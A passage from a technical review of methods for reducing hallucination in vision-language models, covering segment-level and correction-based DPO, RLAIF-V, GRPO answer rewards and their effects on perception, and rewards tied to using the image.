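Work on text-only models also supports this. *Context Blindness in DPO* lists length bias among DPO's limitations. In *BA-DPO* (2026), training a model with ordinary DPO on real annotators' choices made its answers longer. For the larger of two models, the judge ranked the training methods in order of answer length. Some of the preference for longer answers may be deserved, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

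There is less evidence on whether annotators favour confident answers. An annotator who can't verify a detail may mistake a definite answer for a well-informed one, but Sun and colleagues did not test this separately, and their instructions called for honest uncertainty. Their examples are mixed. In one, LLaVA-RLHF identified the location of a photograph as George Bush Intercontinental Airport and described a sign with the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and Houston has another large airport. In another, the question was about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, but the motorcycle had no rider. LLaVA-RLHF answered that the image did not provide enough information, whereas earlier versions had guessed.

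Style can have the same effect as length. If chosen answers end with a remark about the scene's mood more often than rejected ones do, training makes such remarks more likely, whatever the annotators' reasons for their choices. More detailed labels should reduce this confusion because they tie the judgment to particular words.

### M-HalDetect: labels within the description

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) collected labels of this kind in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, which introduced the M-HalDetect dataset. InstructBLIP generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images, and ten annotators marked segments of the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective commentary that can't be checked against the image.

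The researchers used it in two ways. They first trained a reward model to classify each sentence, counting a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was. The reward model was right about 79% of the time when it only had to separate inaccurate sentences from the rest. InstructBLIP, with no further training, then wrote 16 or 64 descriptions of a new image, and the reward model picked the one with the best average sentence score.

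The other use was a variant of DPO without pairs. For a segment $y$ that follows the text $x$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\pm \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

with a plus sign for accurate segments and a minus sign for inaccurate ones. A description with one invented chair therefore keeps its credit for everything else.

People then labelled new descriptions of 50 images. The table gives the share of words in accurate segments, leaving analysis out of the count.

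| InstructBLIP | Accurate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, most probable words | 71 |
| Segment-level DPO, most probable words | 83 |
| Segment-level DPO, random sampling | 75 |
| Best of 16 descriptions | 82 |
| Best of 64 descriptions | 87 |
| Worst of 64 descriptions | 53 |

Segment-level DPO cut the inaccurate share from 29% to 17%. Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 descriptions cut it to 13%, but took 64 times as much compute as writing one. The reward model also helped with descriptions from other models, where choosing the best of 16 raised the accurate share from 48% to 71% for mPLUG-Owl and from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA.

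Style remained a problem even with labels within the text. A reward model that treated analysis as accurate gave it very high scores, probably because harmless commentary is easier to recognize than a correct description, so selection would have favoured texts that described less. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this by making analysis a separate class. They also tried training against analysis, which left accuracy at 70%, or 58% with random sampling. InstructBLIP often ended with a sentence of commentary, and their explanation is that making this sentence less probable also delayed the end of the text, so the model kept generating text after it had no more accurate description to give.

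The evaluation measured how accurate the descriptions were, but not how much of the image they covered. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the descriptions were slightly more generic after training, and perhaps less precise.

### RLHF-V: correcting the faulty words

Yu and colleagues took 1,400 prompts and responses from Muffin, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, and asked annotators to replace each hallucinated segment with a correct one. The average response had 64 words and between two and three corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers, so more than half dealt with errors that CHAIR does not count.

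The original response and its corrected version form a nearly identical pair for DPO. For example, "a man stands beside two bicycles near a wall" might be corrected to "a man stands beside three bicycles near a wall". The words before the number are the same in both sentences, so their log-probabilities cancel exactly in the DPO loss, and those of the words after it nearly cancel. Almost all of the training signal therefore falls on "two" and "three", and length or tone can have little influence because they barely differ. Two independently written answers don't overlap in this way, so the signal spreads over every word in both.

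Yu and colleagues strengthened this with "dense" DPO, which gives corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + 5 \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\right],$$

where each $p(y_i)$ is conditional on the input and the preceding words, and $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus five times the number of corrected ones. In a response of 64 words with eight corrected, those eight carry 42% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% in ordinary DPO.

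The share of responses with an invented object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% on Object HalBench, which applies a CHAIR-style count to detailed descriptions of COCO images. The human evaluation used 50 prompts that asked for descriptions and 96 prompts from MMHal-Bench. The table shows the percentage of responses in which annotators found a hallucination.

| Model | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
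|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Extra question-answering data, no corrections | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Corrections, dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Half of the overall drop came from next-word training on VQAv2, a collection of questions about images with human answers, before the model was trained on any corrections. The corrections account for all of the improvement on objects and positions, but little of the improvement on numbers. Giving extra weight to corrected words barely changed the number of responses with a hallucination (81 against 84). If segment corrections are better training data, this is mostly because of the near-identical pairs, not the modified loss.

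To support their claim that corrections are more efficient, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's whole-answer comparisons. Only 200 corrections were enough to reach a similar hallucination rate. Part of this advantage may come from the fact that the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons were between answers by LLaVA.

RLHF-V's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was slightly lower than the 13.6% of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. But GPT-4V's responses mentioned 2.1 times as many objects, and human raters found that it hallucinated less often overall (45.9%). Yu and colleagues also tried to make their model more descriptive by training it on 1,200 of GPT-4V's descriptions. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, including details it could not make out, and its human-rated hallucination rate rose back to 75.3%, about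 where Muffin had started.

### RLAIF-V: open models as checkers

Human corrections are expensive and go out of date when the model changes. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the human annotators with openly available models. The model being trained first writes several responses to the same prompt with the same settings, so that their styles are similar. A language model splits each response into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A vision-language model then answers each question, and a claim counts as wrong if "no" is more probable than "yes". In each pair of responses, the one with fewer wrong claims becomes the preferred response.

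DPO training ran for four rounds of 4,000 prompts, and the latest model generated new responses in each round. This repeated sampling brings the method closer to reinforcement learning, although the preference pairs stay fixed within a round.

Checking claims one at a time was essential. When the checker instead gave each response one overall score, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs. After training on those pairs, 53.1% of responses on Object HalBench mentioned an invented object, almost the same as with no training (54.5%). When the checker scored claims separately, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs, and the rate of responses with invented objects fell to 20.6%. Training on the same amount of feedback from GPT-4V, a stronger model, gave a rate of 37.9%.

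The full training produced these results. The checker was LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, for LLaVA 1.5, while OmniLMM checked its own responses.

| Model | Invented object, Object HalBench (%) | Any hallucination, human evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
| OmniLMM, 12B | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |

The human evaluation, which used the same 146 prompts as RLHF-V, also showed a reduction in hallucination, but a much smaller one than the automatic count showed. OmniLMM had almost stopped inventing common objects, but people still found something false in more than a third of its responses.

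Yu and colleagues also retested the RLHF-V data on LLaVA 1.5. After training on the human corrections, 28.5% of the model's responses contained an invented object, compared with 10.1% after RLAIF-V on the same prompts. The released corrections are of responses from several older models, which make different mistakes from LLaVA 1.5. Style may also matter, because when the researchers kept RLAIF-V's rejected responses but replaced the chosen ones with human-corrected text, the rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the corrected text was more accurate. They suspect the model learned superficial differences between the two kinds of text.

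Counting wrong claims favours short responses, because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore discarded pairs in which the chosen response was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. Scoring responses by the share of their claims that were wrong instead gave worse results. They also found a bias towards short responses when they used the trained OmniLMM model's DPO reward to pick the best of 64 responses by LLaVA 1.5. That reward is a sum over words, and the responses it selected were 7.7 words shorter than average. When they divided the reward by length, the selected responses were 3.9 words longer than average.

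Neither the count nor the length filter penalizes an omission. Of two 90-word responses, one might name five objects while the other names two and mostly describes the light and atmosphere around them. The second has fewer chances to be wrong, so RLAIF-V will tend to choose it.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer an explanation of why RLAIF-V did better than methods based on corrections. DPO's implicit drift penalty makes it very hard to learn a response that the starting model would almost never write, and text corrected by a person or a stronger model is often of this kind. They show that in the limit of zero probability, DPO cannot learn the response at all. Real models rarely assign exactly zero, so in practice the difficulty is a matter of degree. RLAIF-V avoids it because the model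 wrote both responses in each pair. However, an error that appears in both responses goes uncorrected, as when the model calls every large dog a husky.

The paper's own method uses GPT-4V to correct the responses, then trains the model on the corrected text with next-word prediction, so that the model is more likely to produce it before DPO begins. With 4,800 examples, the method reduced hallucination more than the previous best method did with 16,000, on both AMBER and Object HalBench.

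Preference pairs usually vary the response and keep the image fixed. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) argues that models trained on such pairs still fail to make full use of their input.

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) made the most direct check on omissions by retesting four public models, all made from LLaVA 1.5 by preference training. The models are RLAIF-V; CHAIR-DPO, the detector-based method of Compagnoni and colleagues; CSR, which scores its own responses with help from CLIP; and HA-DPO, whose rejected responses contain hallucinations. Each model described 500 COCO images in detail. Recall here means coverage, and F1 combines it with precision.

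| Model | CHAIRi (%) | Recall (%) | Object F1 | Words | Object types per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 14.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 84 | 2.8 |

All four models invented fewer objects but also named fewer real ones. None clearly improved F1 beyond what chance could explain. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's, yet named one fewer object type on average. By Lee's figures, RLAIF-V dropped roughly two invented types for every real one it lost.

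Lee then measured how much of the improvement the original model could achieve just by stopping sooner. At every step, a language model can output an end marker instead of another word. Lee raised the marker's score until LLaVA 1.5 named as few real objects as RLAIF-V did. Without any training, its CHAIRi fell from 14.4% to about 7.7%, which is 61% of the reduction needed to match RLAIF-V's 3.4%. The same method achieved 77% of the reduction for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 images, the shares were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over the original model at equal recall.

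RLAIF-V did best in this test. It kept an advantage of four to five points of CHAIRi at equal recall. On AMBER, its coverage fell by less than two points, and stopping sooner reproduced only 20% of its gain. RLAIF-V therefore made the model more accurate about objects, but by less than its headline figures. The retest covered only common objects, so it did not measure how much correct detail about colours, positions or numbers the models lost. It also did not include LLaVA-RLHF or RLHF-V.

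When Lee matched captions by word count instead of recall, stopping sooner explained at most 24% of any model's gain, so controlling for length would have missed most of its effect. Forcing RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to write more recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, and about 95% of the added mentions repeated objects that the caption had already named.

The original model's caption for the same image named about half of the objects that these three models missed. Lee added the missed objects that the original model had named with high confidence to the trained models' captions. On new images, this restored recall to within a point of the original model's. The share of named object types that were invented stayed below the original model's, by 5.2 points for RLAIF-V, 1.9 for CHAIR-DPO and 1.1 for CSR.

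## From 2025: rewarding correct answers to questions about images

Preference training requires people or other models to compare answers. Many questions about images need no comparison because they have a short correct answer that a program can check, such as the size of an angle or the year with the tallest bar in a chart. In 2025 many developers began training vision-language models on such questions, using the method that had just worked for mathematical reasoning in text, most prominently in the language model DeepSeek-R1. Scores on visual maths tests rose, but the effect on perception varied between studies. Much of that variation seems to come from whether the training questions could be answered without the image.

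### The recipe

Each training example has an image, a question and a correct answer. The model answers the question several times, often five, writing out its reasoning first. The usual outcome reward, as in *HopChain* (2026), is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the rewards for the different answers to the same question. Some developers also reward the format. For example, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives half a point for a correct answer and half for marking exactly one passage as the answer.

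The method is inexpensive to run because it needs an answer key but no reward model or annotators, and it is still in use. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) used it in *LoopVL* as the final stage of training for a new model with about one billion parameters. This reinforcement learning stage used only 6 million tokens of data, compared with 16.8 billion for the supervised fine-tuning before it.

### A correct answer from a wrong description

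Suppose the question is which year had the highest sales in a bar chart, and the model answers four times. The first output misreads the labels, describes a decline that the chart does not show, and happens to name the right year. The second reads every bar correctly but then names the wrong year. The other two are wrong throughout. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantages are therefore

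$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

Training makes every word of the first output more probable, including the false description, and every word of the second less probable, including the accurate one. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead.)

One lucky guess does little harm. If a false description doesn't affect whether the answer is right, its positive and negative advantages cancel out over many samples, and it stays about as common as before. Training makes it rarer only if it tends to lead to wrong answers, and more common if it tends to lead to right ones. For example, a model that assumes every triangle is isosceles will earn more reward if most of the training problems have isosceles triangles.

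Guessing often gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question. If a model guesses at random four times on a question with four options, the group of four outputs has a $1 - 0.25^4 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$ chance of containing both a right and a wrong answer. When it does, GRPO updates the model even though none of the outputs used the picture.

A score of zero also does not show whether the model misread the image, reasoned badly or expressed its answer badly, as *MIRL* (2026) points out. According to *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only a few tokens in a chain of reasoning depend much on the image, yet they get the same credit as the rest.

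In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the reward follows perception. They used pictures of Sudoku puzzles and of graph-colouring puzzles, where connected points must have different colours. The model first copied the puzzle into text and then solved it, and a program checked the two parts separately. The reward's correlation with correct reasoning was between 0.65 and 1.00, while its correlation with correct copying was only between 0.34 and 0.43. The main reason for the difference is that an accurate copy gets no reward unless the reasoning that follows it also succeeds. Luck explains less of it, since people and models rarely solve a Sudoku by accident.

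The correlation with perception is still positive, and both skills improved with training. For one of the two models, the share of Sudokus solved from the picture rose from 18.4% to 50.6%. But reasoning improved more than perception for both models on both puzzles. *Seeing with You* (2026) reports the same pattern on We-Math, a test of visual maths, where GRPO reduced reasoning errors greatly but perception errors only slightly.

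*VTPerception-R1* (2025) cites a manual audit in which 67% of the errors of GRPO-trained models came from perception. That share can be high even if training has improved perception. For example, if training reduces reasoning errors from 50 to 20 and perception errors from 50 to 40, perception's share rises from 50% to 67%.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight publicly released reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models did worse than their base models on five tests of perception, including MMHal-Bench, at both three and seven billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

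On four of the tests, Liu and colleagues also grouped the models by training method. The base models did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did worst.

They also built a test, RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing benchmarks. For open-ended perception questions, GPT-4o scores the response from 0 to 6 against a reference answer, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination. These are the results for the models with seven billion parameters.

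| Model | Training | Perception (%) | Length of perception answers | Reasoning (%) | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Supervised, then RL | 55.7 | 163 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | Supervised, then RL | 59.2 | 188 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3 | 90 | 51.8 | 0.63 |
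| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3 | 110 | 50.4 | 0.52 |

Liu and colleagues computed the last column by making each model reason at several lengths and recording both accuracies at each length. They rescaled the accuracies to run from 0 to 1, plotted perception against reasoning, and took the area under the curve. A high value means perception accuracy stays high as reasoning accuracy rises. ThinkLite-VL has the highest perception accuracy at its normal length but one of the lower RH-AUC values.

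All four models trained only with reinforcement learning had higher perception accuracy and wrote shorter answers than the two with a supervised stage. The pattern is less clear for the models with three billion parameters, where LLM-R1, trained only with reinforcement learning, scored 48.7% and Curr-ReFT, which also had a supervised stage, scored 50.6%. With 500 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

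Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to predicting the next one. The reasoning model gave less weight to image tokens than the base model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more weight to the text of the instruction. They then made a model reason for longer without retraining it. To do this, they took the average difference between its internal vectors for long and short chains of reasoning and added it to the model's vectors as it ran. Attention to the image fell further. When asked whether a picture contained a grey wall, the model answered correctly at its normal reasoning length but incorrectly when it reasoned for longer.

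However, as reasoning grew longer, accuracy typically rose before it fell, on both perception and reasoning tests. MMHal-Bench scores were best with short or moderate reasoning, while MathVista, a visual maths test, benefited from longer reasoning. Leaving the reasoning section empty made the models worse at both.

These comparisons are weak evidence that the answer reward itself caused the decline. The models differ in their training data, from 6,000 maths problems for MM-R1 to more than 150,000 examples for R1-OneVision, and in the rest of their training recipes. Liu and colleagues did not retrain any models, and they describe their conclusions as observational. Writing out the reasoning may also lower accuracy. When Qian and colleagues prompted LoopVL to reason step by step, with no change to its training, its accuracy tended to fall on short questions that it could answer directly. Several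 of the tests also count wrong answers, and a model can answer wrongly without saying anything false about the image.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, came closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. They examined three training recipes whose developers had released a model after each stage, and compared each final model with the supervised model it started from. Their vision score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a black one.

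| Recipe | Base model | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| MMR1 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| Revisual | 38 | 40 | 35 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the vision score in two recipes and raised it in the third, but average accuracy on visual maths and logic tests rose at every stage in all three. Two of the final models had a higher vision score than the base model. The score is flawed in a way that puts trained models at a disadvantage, because it drops when a model gets better at guessing answers without the image, even if the model uses real images just as well as before.

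Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased attention to image tokens in all three recipes, mostly in the middle and later layers. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but they compared reasoning models with their base models, while Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with the intermediate supervised models. Both results could hold if the supervised stage reduces attention to the image and reinforcement learning restores part of it. Measuring attention is a poor substitute for testing perception, since attention rose even in the two recipes whose vision score fell.

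### Training on blank and random images

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the training images matter. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 training problems, each with a diagram and some text. One model received the real diagrams, another received blank images, and a third received diagrams picked at random from the dataset. They then evaluated all the models on four visual maths tests with the correct images. The table gives the models' average scores.

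| Images during training | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO training | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Real | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random | 42.45 | 54.23 |

For the smaller model, real images were clearly best, and blank images produced half as much gain. For the larger model, blank images produced 86% of the gain from real images. Random images did 0.7 points better than real ones, but that difference is too small to show that wrong diagrams are better.

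The result was similar with two datasets other than Geometry3K. With MMR1-V0, a collection of 7,000 visual maths problems, training on blank images produced 83% of the gain for the smaller model and 88% for the larger one. With CLEVR, an older visual reasoning dataset, the larger model averaged 52.37 after training on blank images and 51.93 after training on real ones.

Training on blank images can work because the text is sometimes enough to answer the question or make a good guess. Before training, the larger model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems with a blank image. At that rate, at most about 40% of groups of five outputs contain both a right and a wrong answer. The model learns nothing from the remaining groups, nearly all of which contain only wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some rewarded outputs contain sound reasoning in text, and that the model learns from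 those.

They conclude that this kind of training mainly strengthens reasoning in text and makes models rely more on textual priors, which are expectations based on language rather than the image. Some of their evidence supports the first claim. On MathVerse, which sorts questions by how much information is in the text, normal training raised the larger model's accuracy by five points on the questions with the most text, but by only one or two points on the three types with less text.

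A test by Zhang and colleagues goes against the second claim. When they replaced the evaluation images with blanks, the normally trained 7B model lost 22.84 points and the untrained one lost 21.69. Each lost about 43% of its score, so the trained model still depended on the images as much as before. The 3B model lost 42% of its score after normal training and 40% before. The training images contributed little to the 7B model's improvement, but this doesn't show that the model ignores images when it answers.

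Ye and colleagues found the same thing on Geometry3K, with three runs of the 3B model for each condition. Training on plain grey images recovered 52% of the gain from real images for the 3B model and 78% for the 7B model. When they removed the images at test, no version of the 3B model gained more than five points over the base model. The improvement therefore depended on having an image at test, but the model could learn much of it without real images.

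They then used purpose-made plots and tables to test separately two skills that a maths score combines: reading the value at a position marked by an arrow or other cue, and finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate. The 3B model's accuracy at reading marked values rose by 14.3 points with real training images and 13.8 with grey ones. Its accuracy at finding named points hardly changed with real images (+1.8) and fell slightly with grey ones (−2.8).

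With longer training, the 3B model got worse at finding named points. In two runs of 400 steps on real images, its accuracy on that task fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%, while its accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. The decline may depend on training the vision encoder, which the shorter runs had left fixed. The 7B model, trained on real images for the usual time, improved by 3.5 points at finding named points.

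These experiments all concern maths and diagrams. The text of a geometry problem often includes some of the information the model needs, but a request to describe a photograph gives no information about what is in it. None of the experiments measured whether the trained models invented or omitted more when describing an image.

### When answer rewards improved perception

Ye and colleagues next kept the same reward but changed the questions. They generated plots of eight or twelve labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Most plots were paired with a second plot in which a single change gave the same question a different answer. Without the image, the untrained 7B model answered these questions correctly 0.3% of the time.

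After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model's accuracy on new plots with 20 points, more than any plot it had trained on, rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. This time the model did learn from the images. In a comparison after 30 steps, repeated with four random seeds, training on grey plots had almost no effect, while training on real ones raised accuracy by 35 percentage points more.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added a caption of the plot to each training prompt, so that the model could find the answer by reading. The model still earned nearly the maximum reward during training, but its accuracy when answering from the image alone rose by only 12 points, compared with 32 when it was trained without captions. The reward and the images were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from whether the model needed the image to earn the reward.

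Accuracy also rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on a separate test of finding named points, but it barely improved on tables or on plots with the point already marked. Training only on the artificial plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one third artificial and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this drop and kept most of the benefit. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on photographs.

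Even when questions require the image, rewarding correct answers teaches a model little if it almost never gets one right. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) applied GRPO to two Qwen3-VL models on spatial reasoning problems. With plain images, accuracy stayed near zero, going from 1.4% to 0.8% for the smaller model and from 0.2% to 0.4% for the larger one. With text symbols added to the images to mark the relevant structure, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 5.2% for the smaller model and from 1.2% to 5.8% for the larger one. A model that is almost always wrong produces few groups of answers whose rewards differ, so GRPO has little to learn from. But the smaller model started at 1.4% in both cases, so the plain images must also have been harder to learn from for some other reason.

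Several studies found that perception improved on ordinary material. For *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly seven simple questions about the diagram in each of 926 geometry problems, such as which angle measures 50 degrees. Reinforcement learning improved the answers to these questions in all the models they tested, including R1-OneVision, which had the lowest perception score in the RH-Bench table above. It also made answers more consistent across rotated, flipped and relabelled versions of the diagram. Supervised training on images with worked reasoning lowered both perception and consistency.

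Models got better at recognizing parallel lines and points on the same line, but still had difficulty with perpendicular lines and marks for equal length. Supervised training on text alone also improved the answers, and Chung and colleagues found that the models wrote "Wait" more often when the training had corrected their answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rechecking a first impression. Chung and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, compared released models with different training data. The two sets of results may be compatible, because practice on geometry can improve the reading of diagrams without helping a model count people in a photograph.

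Controlled comparisons with supervised training also favour the answer reward. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, keeping all other settings the same. The GRPO version scored higher on vision-language benchmarks. Its vision encoder, tested separately from the language model, was 1.9 points better at classifying photographs and 1.8 points better at marking out the objects in them.

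*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compared two ways to train perception before training reasoning: next-word training on captions and reinforcement learning with an answer reward. The answer reward gave higher average perception scores for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) also reports better results than supervised fine-tuning on locating objects and on telling similar categories apart. In tasks like these, the answer is a statement about the image, so a model that misperceives the image usually loses the reward. These comparisons mainly help a developer choose between the two methods, because a model can beat a supervised competitor without having improved on its own starting point.

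Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on real-world visual questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO that rewarded only the answer. The model's score on HallusionBench, a hallucination test that covers visual illusions and answers based on language habits, rose from 61.2 after the supervised stage to 63.6 after GRPO. Adding a reward for accurate perception did not raise the score further. The gain is small and comes from one model, but it contrasts with the decline that Liu and colleagues found.

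HallusionBench consists of questions, so it doesn't measure what a model invents in a free description. The 2,728 examples in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) also include descriptions. The paper separates hallucinations that a user would notice at once from those that are hard to check. For example, if a caption calls a boat wooden, the user may be unable to tell from the picture whether it is. Three models trained for accuracy alone, with a method closely related to GRPO, were 5.8 to 9.7 points less accurate on the hard-to-check cases than versions whose reward took the difficulty of checking into account. The accuracy reward had therefore left many avoidable errors of the kind that users are least likely to catch.

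## Rewards for using the image and for declining to answer

Rewarding a model for correct answers also reinforces lucky guesses and answers that it could have given without the picture. Since 2025, researchers have tried to fix this by adding terms to the reward or changing the training examples. Most of the additions raised scores on hallucination tests, but the ablations seldom show that the new reward caused the whole gain. Training a model to say "I don't know" can also reduce wrong answers, but the model usually then refuses some questions that it could have answered.

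### Predictions with and without the image

If a model gives the same confident answer when the picture is missing, its confidence can't come from the picture. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VES-RFT*, turned this comparison into a reward. During training they run the model on each prompt with the image and again without it, and measure how uncertain it is about a decision $z$. For a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?", $z$ is yes or no. For a caption, $z$ records which of COCO's 80 object types the caption mentions. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero for a certain model and highest when all options are equally probable. The reward for a prompt $x$ and image $v$ is the drop in entropy that the image produces, with negative values set to zero:

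$$r_{\text{ves}} = \max\big(0,\; H(p(z \mid x)) - H(p(z \mid x, v))\big).$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a picture contains a dog and, without the image, gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, an entropy of 1 bit. If the image raises "yes" to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits and the reward is 0.71. The reward is the same whether or not the picture contains a dog, so a model can earn it by becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

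A reward based on the change in entropy can also miss a correct use of the image. For example, a model asked whether there is a giraffe in a kitchen might be 95% sure of "no" before it receives the picture, and 95% sure of "yes" after the picture shows one. The image has corrected the answer, but the entropy is the same before and after, so the reward is zero.

Hou and colleagues therefore add a correctness reward with equal weight. For yes-or-no questions, it is 1 for a right answer. For captions, the *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* defines it as $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i - \text{CHAIR}_s$, again with negative values set to zero. For a single caption, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1 if the caption includes any invented object, so the formula gives 1 to every caption without an invented object and 0 to all others. A caption that mentions only "a person" in a crowded street receives a reward of 1.

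On yes-or-no questions, the entropy term depends only on the question and the image, so every answer in a GRPO group gets the same value from it, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. As the formula stands, the term can affect training only through captions, where the entropy estimate depends on the words of each sampled caption.

Paper Notes' *VES-RFT*, a summary of the paper, gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 with each reward alone.

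| Reward | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 15.8 | 82.0 |
| Entropy drop only | 51.0 | 15.2 | 84.9 |
| Correctness only | 47.6 | 14.6 | 86.0 |
| Both | 42.8 | 14.0 | 87.0 |

Together, the two rewards lowered CHAIRs by 12.8 points and CHAIRi by 1.8, and raised POPE accuracy by 4.92 points. The correctness reward alone had a larger effect than the entropy term, but adding the entropy term lowered CHAIRs by another 4.8 points. Because the correctness reward is based on CHAIR, part of the improvement is again on the metric used for training.

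CHAIRs fell much more than CHAIRi, which could mean that the captions mention fewer objects. On AMBER, though, the share of invented objects fell from 7.7% to 5.2% while coverage fell only from 51.6% to 50.6%, so omissions explain little of the improvement there. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of invented objects fell from 6.3% to 4.9% and coverage fell from 52.3% to 50.3%.

Most of LLaVA-1.5's accuracy gain on POPE came from missing fewer objects, not from hallucinating less. The model answered "yes" to 41.6% of the questions before training and 45.2% after it. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so these figures imply that the model recognized 74% of the present objects before training and 82% after it, while its false "yes" answers about absent objects only fell from 9.6% to 8.2%.

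Removing the whole image is also a crude test, because an answer can depend on the wrong part of the picture. *Evidence-RL* blanks out one object's region and measures how much support for the answer falls, compared with blanking out a matched region elsewhere. It rewards dependence on the object's region only when the answer is correct, so confident wrong answers do not earn this reward. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, instead check the model's perception and train it on the subsequent reasoning only if it passes. They report a MathVerse score 6.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO's.

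### A description good enough to answer from

In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary GRPO. The model's scores on video understanding and visual maths rose, but its scores on two hallucination tests fell. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the model misdescribing the scene at the start of its reasoning and then building on the mistake.

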